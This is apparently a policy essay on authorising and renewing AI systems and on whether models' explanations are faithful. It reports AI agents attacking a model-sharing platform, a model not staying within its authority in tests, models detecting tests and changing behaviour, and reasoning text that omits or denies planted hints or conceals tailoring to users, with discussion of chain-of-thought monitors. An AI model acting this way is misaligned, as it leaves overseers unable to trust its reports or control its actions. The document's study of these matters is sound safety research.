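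The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans, and normally approves a particular version of a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get permission for later versions in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they might have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new application.

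For example, the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring lung disease, updated it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes two further safeguards: no patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test, and the new version had to do no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. This is close to a renewal test, except that the manufacturer carries it out.

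Few devices have these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. It also found that the public summaries reported race or ethnicity for only 26 of the 168 devices, so outsiders often won't be able to check how an update affects minority patients.

The larger weakness is that a manufacturer has to return to the FDA when it changes the device in a way that the plan doesn't cover, but not when the patients change and the software stays the same. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event. The FDA can order a recall or withdraw a device from sale only after it learns of the problem.

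Generative AI will make this harder. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it, which sets no policy but asks for comments by October 19. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may need to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model it is built on.

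California's regulation of driverless taxis is the clearest case of an authority withdrawing permission. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

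On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise hadn't shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, while Cruise said it had played the full video. Cruise then hired a law firm, which concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

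The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video, and it didn't need to wait for a court to find Cruise liable. The case also shows how heavily a regulator can depend on the operator for evidence. Cruise never regained the permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

California has since added milder measures. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Police previously had no good way to do this because there was no driver to ticket. In April 2025 the DMV also proposed overhauling its permit rules so that it could limit a company's fleet size, speeds or operating area instead of suspending everything. A regulator whose only option is a total ban will probably hesitate to use it for a moderate problem.

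The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on the US government's own use of AI in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the system.

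That rule is strong as written, but the agency applies it to itself. Someone who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment, though that person can work for the same agency. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement when following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must reassess waivers every year and report them to the budget office, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if exceptions become routine.

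Under the EU AI Act, a provider must repeat a system's assessment after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count, much as under an FDA plan. Providers must also collect performance data throughout a system's life, and public authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market.

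A certificate from an outside body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. But providers of most high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and public benefits assess the systems themselves, so there is no certificate to expire. Under the 2026 amendments, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

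Requiring reassessment whenever a system changes gives companies a reason not to change it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the paperwork and cost of reassessment often lead manufacturers of medical AI to sell a fixed model, even though its accuracy gradually declines as patients and clinical practice change. Provisions for planned changes reduce this problem only when the manufacturer can foresee the changes. If reassessment were instead triggered by results, such as a rise in overturned decisions, it would apply equally to systems that had changed and those left unchanged when they needed updating.

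### A worked renewal test

Suppose an authority will renew a system's permission for another year only if the operator shows that serious errors affect fewer than 0.2% of decisions. Experts check a random sample of 10,000 decisions from the past year and find 12 serious errors, or 0.12%. Because another sample might have contained more, the authority uses a one-sided 95% upper limit, U. This is the error rate at which a sample would contain 12 or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

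Σ (k = 0 to 12) C(10,000, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(10,000 − k) = 0.05

Here C(10,000, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions from 10,000. Solving for U gives about 0.194%, so the system passes. With 13 errors, U would be about 0.207%, and the system would fail.

A single disputed case can therefore decide the result. The operator has a strong incentive to argue that the thirteenth error wasn't serious, so the authority should define "serious" before the review and have someone with no stake in the result classify the cases.

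The test is also harder to pass than the 0.2% limit suggests:

| True rate of serious errors | Expected errors in the sample | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 5 | 99.8% |
| 0.10% | 10 | 79% |
| 0.15% | 15 | 27% |
| 0.20% | 20 | 4% |

A system with half the permitted error rate fails the test about one time in five, because the operator has to prove that the system is good enough. If the authority instead had to prove, at the same level of confidence, that the system was too bad, it could withdraw permission only after finding 29 errors. From 13 to 28 errors, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. That choice matters more than most arguments about whether the limit should be 0.2% or 0.25%.

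A system that makes ten million decisions a year can pass with an error rate of 0.12%, which means 12,000 serious errors a year. All 12 errors in the sample might concern one small minority, whose error rate would then be far above the limit. The test treats a wrongly delayed payment and a wrongly refused operation alike if both count as serious. It also assumes that the experts notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the 12 errors they found imply an upper limit of about 0.24% on the true error rate, and the system should have failed.

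A yearly average can hide a recent fault too. Suppose the error rate was 0.05% for 11 months, then an update raised it to 0.5% for the twelfth. If the number of decisions was the same each month, the average for the year is under 0.09%. The system will then pass about nine times in ten, even though its current error rate is two and a half times the limit. An expiry date therefore works best alongside triggers for an early review, with incident reports and reversed decisions as part of the evidence.

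Finally, the operator mustn't be able to keep drawing new samples until one passes. At a true rate of 0.2%, each sample has only a 4% chance of passing, but 20 samples have about a 55% chance of producing at least one pass.

### Who authorises frontier models

The developers of the most capable AI models mostly authorise themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and treats developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for these models.

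Developers sometimes decide not to proceed with their own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September OpenAI paused further work with its most capable models. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

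These decisions probably cost the companies a good deal, so self-authorisation can constrain them. But each company chose the tests, judged the results and could reverse its decision. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which is a standard outsiders can't check. The public also hears mainly about the refusals and can't tell how many releases an independent authority would have stopped.

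Outside evaluators could improve on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers embed third-party evaluators in their companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see evidence that outsiders can't, such as failed tests and the arguments before a release. But to act as an authority, they would need the power to stop a release. The right to publish objections without the company's consent would be a weaker substitute.

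Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. The consequences for a developer that fails one will determine whether these audits are more than monitoring.

Independence won't help much if the authority can't judge the evidence. Rost argues that every kind of oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate the system for itself, and notes that recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour. Full access to a model's weights doesn't solve that problem. His ratings are one analyst's judgements of six cases, and he acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. His concern is still a reason to base renewal partly on records from actual use, where a model has less opportunity to behave as if it were being tested.

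### Independent certification

Private certification might fill some of the gap where the law requires no permit. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that buyers can't tell a trustworthy AI system from an untrustworthy one with similar marketing, so companies get little reward for investing in safety. Companies that publish their systems' faults can even be at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, because competitors and plaintiffs can use the information. They propose an independent certificate based on verified results in use, including evidence that the system does some good.

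Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a more concrete method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Assessors interview the people responsible for a system at each stage, grade the process and its results against a rubric, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their opinions. They describe the findings as early evidence that the method is useful, but don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes.

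A certificate can lapse, which makes it a better signal than a one-off test. But a company that loses one can usually keep operating, so the loss matters only if buyers, insurers or public agencies refuse to deal with uncertified systems. Companies would also probably choose and pay their certifier, and a certifier that rejects too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor. A regulator could assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, but the scheme would then closely resemble a public permit.

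### Performance and the right to decide

An authority could have all five elements and still face the question of who gave it, or the operator, the right to decide. Abiri (2026) separates this question from alignment in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He takes legitimacy to concern who may set a system's objectives and whether the people subject to the system accept that authority as justified. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could cause a crisis of legitimacy.

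Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms gave people cheap ways to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that resembles a court and gives reasons for its decisions. He thinks the board can make people more willing to accept how Meta moderates posts, but can't explain why Meta should set the rules at all.

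He proposes three principles. Institutions that a community already recognises as its rule-makers should set the important rules for AI. Operators should publish those rules, and the reasons for them, in a form ordinary people can understand. People also need a credible way to appeal decisions, with an impartial reviewer and a remedy.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that power is rightful. He therefore shows that a system can perform well and lack acceptance, which is different from lacking a moral right to decide. People can accept an authority that has no such right. He cites research in China in which orderly legal procedures, without independent courts or protected rights, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate. Even when the belief is widespread, a minority may reject the system for good reason. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing",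 in which organisations hold consultations and publish rules that constrain nobody.

The opposing view is that good results are a sufficient mandate. If a system allocates hospital beds better than any alternative and so saves lives, insisting on a proper mandate first could mean letting people die. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) defends a related but more careful view. It argues that an authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Patients follow good doctors on much the same basis, without expecting them to be elected.

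Results carry a lot of weight here because a mandate can't make up for bad ones. An elected government ran Robodebt, for example. But it is hard to explain on the results view who decides what counts as a good result. Amsterdam had to choose which error rate to equalise between groups, and no amount of outcome data could have settled that choice. Likewise, someone has to decide that the renewal test's 0.2% limit, which allows one serious error in 500, is acceptable, and the people who will suffer those errors have a strong claim to a say.

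Raz also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. If a neighbour secretly took over someone's savings and earned a higher return, the owner would be richer but could still object. The hospital case differs because no patient could allocate the beds alone, so somebody has to decide for everyone.

The most plausible arrangement is probably for a body that answers to the public to set the scope and the acceptable error rate, and for evidence of results to determine whether a particular system keeps its permission. The need for a public mandate also depends on whether people can switch to an alternative. Someone who dislikes a music recommendation can use another app, but a benefits claimant can't choose a different welfare office.

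### How renewal can fail

Officials may renew permission without scrutiny. A record with no refusals is suspicious but doesn't prove this, since operators with weak systems may withdraw before they apply. An inspector general could test the process by occasionally submitting an application with known faults. Making permission expire unless the authority renews it also helps, as does requiring officials to write down beforehand what result would make them refuse.

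Regulatory capture is harder to detect. Regulators need the operator's data and expertise, may hope to work in the industry later, and can come to see problems as the operator does. Giving the regulator direct access to logs would reduce its dependence on the operator, as the dispute over Cruise's video suggests. Giving affected people the right to demand a review would also help, because their interests differ from those of both the operator and the regulator. Neither measure removes the risk of capture, but if operators authorised themselves, their own interests would govern the decision from the start.

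Renewal also costs money. NIST acknowledges that monitoring for ongoing authorisation can take a lot of time and resources, and it recommends checking samples and adjusting how often to check according to the risk. If experts needed 15 minutes for each of the 10,000 decisions in the renewal test, the review would take 2,500 hours, more than a full year's work for one person. A small town can't afford that, though a national benefits agency can. Towns that use the same product could share one review of the software and each check a smaller sample of local decisions, which would save money but miss some local faults. For trivial uses, it is sensible not to require renewal at all.

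The hardest problem is a system too embedded to switch off. Under NIST's framework, if an official denies authorisation to a running system, all its activity stops. Stopping a system that pays benefits could leave millions of people without money, so the official will almost certainly renew its authorisation whatever the evidence shows. California was able to suspend Cruise partly because few people depended on its cars and San Francisco had other taxis.

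Before first approving a system, an authority can require the operator to maintain a working alternative, so that it can later withdraw permission. The operator might have to keep enough trained staff to handle urgent cases, and to process one day's work without the system each year. The authority can also withdraw permission in stages, first stopping the system from taking new cases and then from making the decisions that do the most harm. These precautions are expensive, and an operator that bought the software to reduce its staff will resist them. But if the operator fails the yearly exercise, the authority learns that it is losing its power to withdraw permission, and it can refuse to let the system expand until the operator restores the alternative.

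## Whether an AI system's explanation is accurate

An operator needs months to build up a record of appeals and corrections, but it can offer an explanation as soon as its system makes a decision. A regulator renewing a permit, or a tenant who has just lost a flat, may take a sensible explanation as a sign that the system works as it should. It is weak evidence of alignment, because the explanation may not report what produced the decision. (Whether an accurate explanation would be enough is a separate question.)

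### Kinds of explanation

The table shows what five kinds of explanation might contain for a refused tenant. The details are invented.

| Kind | Example | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance scores | Old debts lowered the score by 60 points, and steady work raised it by 25 | The tool that calculates them may only approximate the system |
| Statement of change | With $3,000 less debt, the applicant would have passed | Other changes might have worked too |
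| Written reasons | The refusal letter cites high debts | Staff or software can compose the letter after the decision |
| Reasoning text | A language model works through the application before recommending a refusal | The text can leave out something that affected the result |
| Reading of internal states | Measurements inside the model reveal that it has registered the applicant's neighbourhood | The model may not have used that information |

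Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, is what many language models write before their final answer.

Importance scores usually come from a separate tool. LIME, a popular one, makes small changes to a case, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Another, SHAP, starts from a typical output, adds the facts of the case one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each fact makes.

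Correct explanations of different kinds can give different impressions. Suppose a system takes 40 points off a tenant's score only if the tenant has both an old debt and a missed payment. SHAP averages each factor's effect over the orders in which the factors can be added. The first factor added changes nothing and the second lowers the score by 40 points, so SHAP attributes 20 points of the loss to each. But removing either factor would restore all 40 points, so a tenant who read only the SHAP scores would underestimate the benefit of paying off the debt.

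### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone. To test faithfulness, an evaluator usually has to change something and see whether the decision responds as the explanation implies.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained its choice by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The principle is plausible but can't account for both choices. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so chance might explain the reversal, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5,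 also asked each version once, behaved similarly.

Researchers have also shown that a developer can make standard explanation tools conceal what a system's decisions depend on.

### Experiments with planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to language models' prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or an answer attributed to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning text contained no mention of them.

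Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025. They tested two models trained to reason at length, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning text mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did 39% of the time. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

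Some reasoning texts deny an influence on the model's answer rather than just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in a question, although its answer followed one.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are publicly available, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

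These results depend heavily on the method used to judge the text. Young's main judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method first searched for telltale words, counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Claim in the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
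| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(Young left out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and seldom changed an answer.)

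Nearly every text mentioned the professor, but Claude found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A text can mention the professor and then reach the professor's answer through an argument that seems independent. Whether such a text counts as faithful depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model noticed or why it chose its answer.

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier 39%. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement, so the increase isn't evidence of progress.

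Most people see only a model's final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because his prompt told the models to select exactly one option and a short reply didn't need to include reasons. Still, the gap means that the final answer is a poor guide to what influenced it.

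### From a changed answer to a used hint

All these percentages depend on knowing that the model used the hint. Young counted a hint as used if the model switched to the hinted answer after seeing the hint. But a model can also switch to that answer by chance.

An evaluator can estimate how often this happens from the answers that moved elsewhere. Suppose that each question has four options. After testers add a hint, 30% of answers move to the hinted option and 6% move to one of the two remaining options. (These figures are invented.) Those two options attracted about 3% each with no hint in their favour. If the hinted option would also have attracted 3%, then

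share of accidental switches = q / ((n − 2) × p) = 6 / (2 × 30) = 10%

where p is the percentage of answers that moved to the hinted option, q is the percentage that moved elsewhere, and n is the number of options. If the reasoning text acknowledges the hint in 60% of all the switches, it does so in at most 18 / 27, or 67%, of those the hint caused. Chance would then explain some of the missing acknowledgements, but not most of them.

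*CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter design. It uses only wrong hints and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so the model's own errors are less likely to explain a switch to the hinted answer. The questions are also open-ended, because a guess is unlikely to match a particular wrong answer without a list of options.

Even the strictest version shows only that the hint affected the answer, not how. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a text that leaves out the hint can be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It reports that unmentioned hints can affect the answer through the reasoning text, for instance by steering the argument. With larger budgets for reasoning, models mentioned up to 90% of hints in some settings. These findings are a fair correction to the claim that the text plays no part in producing the answer.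 For a refused tenant, though, an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor may be as useless as a false one.

Models' explanations can also be unfaithful without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' responses to ordinary questions. For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

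### Measurements from late 2026

A planted hint is normally in the user's message, but AI agents also get information from emails, notes and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location of the information matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with signs of the user's preference, such as political leaning. They put the same signs either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some were plain summaries, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

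The researchers then counted how often an answer followed the preference without any statement in the reasoning text that the model was tailoring its answer:

unstated tailoring = share of answers that followed the preference × (1 − share of those with a stated decision to tailor)

All 15 models tailored their answers to a preference without saying so more often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling models to name their sources narrowed the gap for seven of them and widened it for four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated tailoring increased for preferences in the user's message.

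The absolute rates need caution because each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by chance. The researchers excluded cases in which the model had already taken the same position without seeing any preference, but that doesn't rule out chance matches. Answers followed the preference 58% of the time when the user's message stated it plainly and 43% of the time when the model had to infer it from a tool result. If the tool results influenced the models less, more of the matches in the second group would be due to chance, with no influence to disclose in the reasoning text, which could explain part of the gap in disclosure.

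Commercial developers publish less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test of the company's most capable released model. OpenAI planted changes in the model's input and used a second model to judge from the reasoning text whether the changes had affected the answer. Astra's reasoning text revealed less than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes empty.

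In two sets of tests, including one on health questions, Astra still did worse when the texts were equally long. The planted changes shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". On the same health questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than its predecessor's did. An auditor who read only the reasoning would miss that improvement.

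These tests can't catch every kind of unfaithful text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match three problems with suitable tests:

| Problem | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Plant a cue and check whether the text acknowledges it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove part of the text and see whether performance falls as expected |
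| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the text and see whether performance falls |

An audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covering disclosures up to mid-October 2026, found that no company reports the full set of results. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, but they measure faithfulness differently, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies.

### Explanations as predictions

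Mayne and colleagues take a more favourable view. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their experiment, other AI models first predicted a model's answer to a slightly changed question without seeing its explanation of the original answer. They then predicted it again with the explanation. The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

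normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the normalised gain is 10 / 30, or about 33%.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer. This suggests models have some information about their own workings that outsiders can't infer from the answer.

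The result is good evidence that explanations carry some information, but it doesn't show that any particular one is reliable. Even the best model's explanations fell short of the possible improvement by almost two-thirds. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. On the income questions, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex and race made little difference. The models therefore seem to have had trouble describing complicated judgements, rather than specifically concealing bias.

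### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A person who reviews a system's advice needs to accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, may raise their overall accuracy without helping them spot errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.50). The explanations did not appear to help people reject wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That small fall could easily be due to chance.

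If both differences are real, and every rejection of wrong advice leads to a right decision, the effect on people's accuracy depends on a, the share of advice that is correct:

change in accuracy = 4.7a − 2.3(1 − a) percentage points

If a system's advice is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise people's accuracy by about 4 points, even though people would catch slightly fewer of the system's mistakes. An operator could report only the overall gain and present it as better human oversight.

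*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports somewhat better results from a fact-checking experiment. The system's explanations identified relevant evidence and described how it supported the verdict or the system's degree of certainty. People who saw them did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports no significant difference in overreliance between the three groups (p = 0.307). Participants rated both kinds of explanation about half a standard deviation more helpful than no explanation, but the explanations did not make them measurably better at rejecting bad advice.

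The form of the explanation probably matters. *Show me the evidence* contrasts its results with earlier studies in which smooth summaries persuaded people of wrong conclusions. Quoted evidence gives readers something to check, although a system could still mislead them by choosing what to quote.

People are also only moderately good at telling when to trust an AI system. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. These figures combine different kinds of explanation, so they don't show what effect an explanation had.

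### Simple models, useful text and internal states

An operator can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model that people can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She recommends using short lists of rules or point-based scores. One list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

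An explanation could be accurate for one decision without matching the model everywhere, so Rudin's argument doesn't rule out all explanations. But her recommendation to use simple models is persuasive for systems that work from a table of facts, as tenant scores and benefit checks often do. An operator that prefers a complex model for such a task should have to show what the complex model does better. For work with free text or images, simple models are usually much less capable, and nobody has built one that can replace a large language model.

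A language model's reasoning text can be useful evidence without being a complete explanation. If a model can't solve a task without writing out intermediate steps, the text must contain some of the reasoning it uses. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models have a harder time evading monitors on such tasks. OpenAI found that monitors with access to Astra's reasoning text did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs.

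Reading the reasoning text helps less in other settings. When Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, to detect answers tailored to a user's preference, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning text added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more.

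*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adds that a model's reasoning text can omit important influences on its answer even when the model needs the text to reach that answer. Models may also need reasoning text for fewer tasks over time. Davies and Bearman note OpenAI's finding that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without any reasoning text.

Training may make a model's explanations more accurate. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, then altered the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning text to see which change affected the answer. Their training methods made the answer depend more on the reasoning text, so the text did more than mention the hint. It is not yet known whether these methods work outside arithmetic, where the influences on an answer are harder to identify.

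Researchers can also examine the model's internal states instead of its text. One method, called probing, records the numbers inside a model as it works and trains a simple classifier to predict something from them. Young notes that researchers have used probes to look for information that is missing from the reasoning text about whether an answer is correct. Finding such information doesn't prove that the model used it. To test that, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

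*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, compares a model's explanation with its internal computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one, which was plausible but not what it had done. The researchers said their method of tracing the model's computation gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

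OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says its results underscore the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reasoning text. Evidence from the model's internals could meet part of that need, but gathering it requires access to the model's weights, which commercial developers rarely give to outsiders. A regulator would therefore have to obtain that access or rely on the developer's own researchers.

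## What an accurate explanation leaves undecided

Suppose a regulator gets access to a lender's model and confirms that the lender's explanations are accurate. The model refused a loan of €8,000 to Nadia, a hypothetical applicant, and her refusal letter gives the reason as "insufficient credit history". This is accurate, because the model would have approved the loan if her credit history had been longer.

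The refusal could still be a mistake, and Nadia could still be unable to do anything about it, because:

1. The data about her may be wrong.
2. The rule that the model applied may be unjustified.
3. Her explanation can't show how the model treats other people.
4. Knowing the reason gives her no power to change the result.

### The record may be wrong

Suppose Nadia has borrowed and repaid money for nine years. She changed her surname when she married, and the credit bureau's file under her new name goes back only 14 months. The letter correctly describes why the model refused her, but the record it used was false.

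Nadia knows how long she has been borrowing, so some explanations would expose the mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose bank refuses her because it has the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her that she would have passed with a ratio below a certain figure, she can see that hers is already below it. But she learns this only if the bank happens to mention that factor and gives the figure. Nadia's letter gives no figure, so she may conclude that nine years isn't enough. Huang and Grote suggest the simpler remedy of showing applicants their records and asking whether they are correct.

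Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that applicants usually know only the data they entered themselves. A lender may also use public records, which can belong to someone else with the same name.

### The rule may be unjustified

Now suppose the record is right. Nadia moved from abroad and really does have only 14 months of credit history in her new country. Her explanation identifies the rule that the model applied, but she can't tell from it whether the rule is any good. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions that a lender might make:

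right decision: approve if she would repay

warranted decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for the true facts of the kind the lender considers, p(x) is the real probability that a person with those facts repays, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts. The lender has only its record of the facts, x̃, and its model's estimate of the probability, p̂. An accurate explanation describes how the model got from x̃ to a refusal, but it provides no evidence that p̂ is close to p.

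Even if the lender's tests show that the model is right 95% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in twenty, and Nadia may have good reason to think she is one of them. She might have repaid loans abroad for ten years, which the model doesn't take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence". A lender rarely has a model that can weigh them, so a person has to do it.

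The same problem arises in government. If the law makes a benefit depend on "medical necessity", software that assesses applicants will consider some signs of necessity and leave out others. In Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, two organisers of a workshop on government AI recommend that applicants have the right to present relevant factors that the software left out.

An explanation can also look suspicious because it conflicts with common sense. Suppose it shows that Nadia's score would have risen if she had asked for a larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to hers. Nearly every model does, so the conflict isn't enough to overturn the decision to refuse her the loan.

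They propose a different check, in which the lender trains many equally good models and compares their decisions. If 60 out of 100 refuse Nadia and 40 approve her, at least 40 are wrong, whichever decision is warranted. A lender that picked one of these models at random would have at least a 40% chance of deciding wrongly.

Freiesleben and colleagues think such disagreement can justify reversing a refusal, which seems too strong because the 40% is not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If the refusal is warranted, the 40 models that would have approved her are wrong. Still, the disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at her file.

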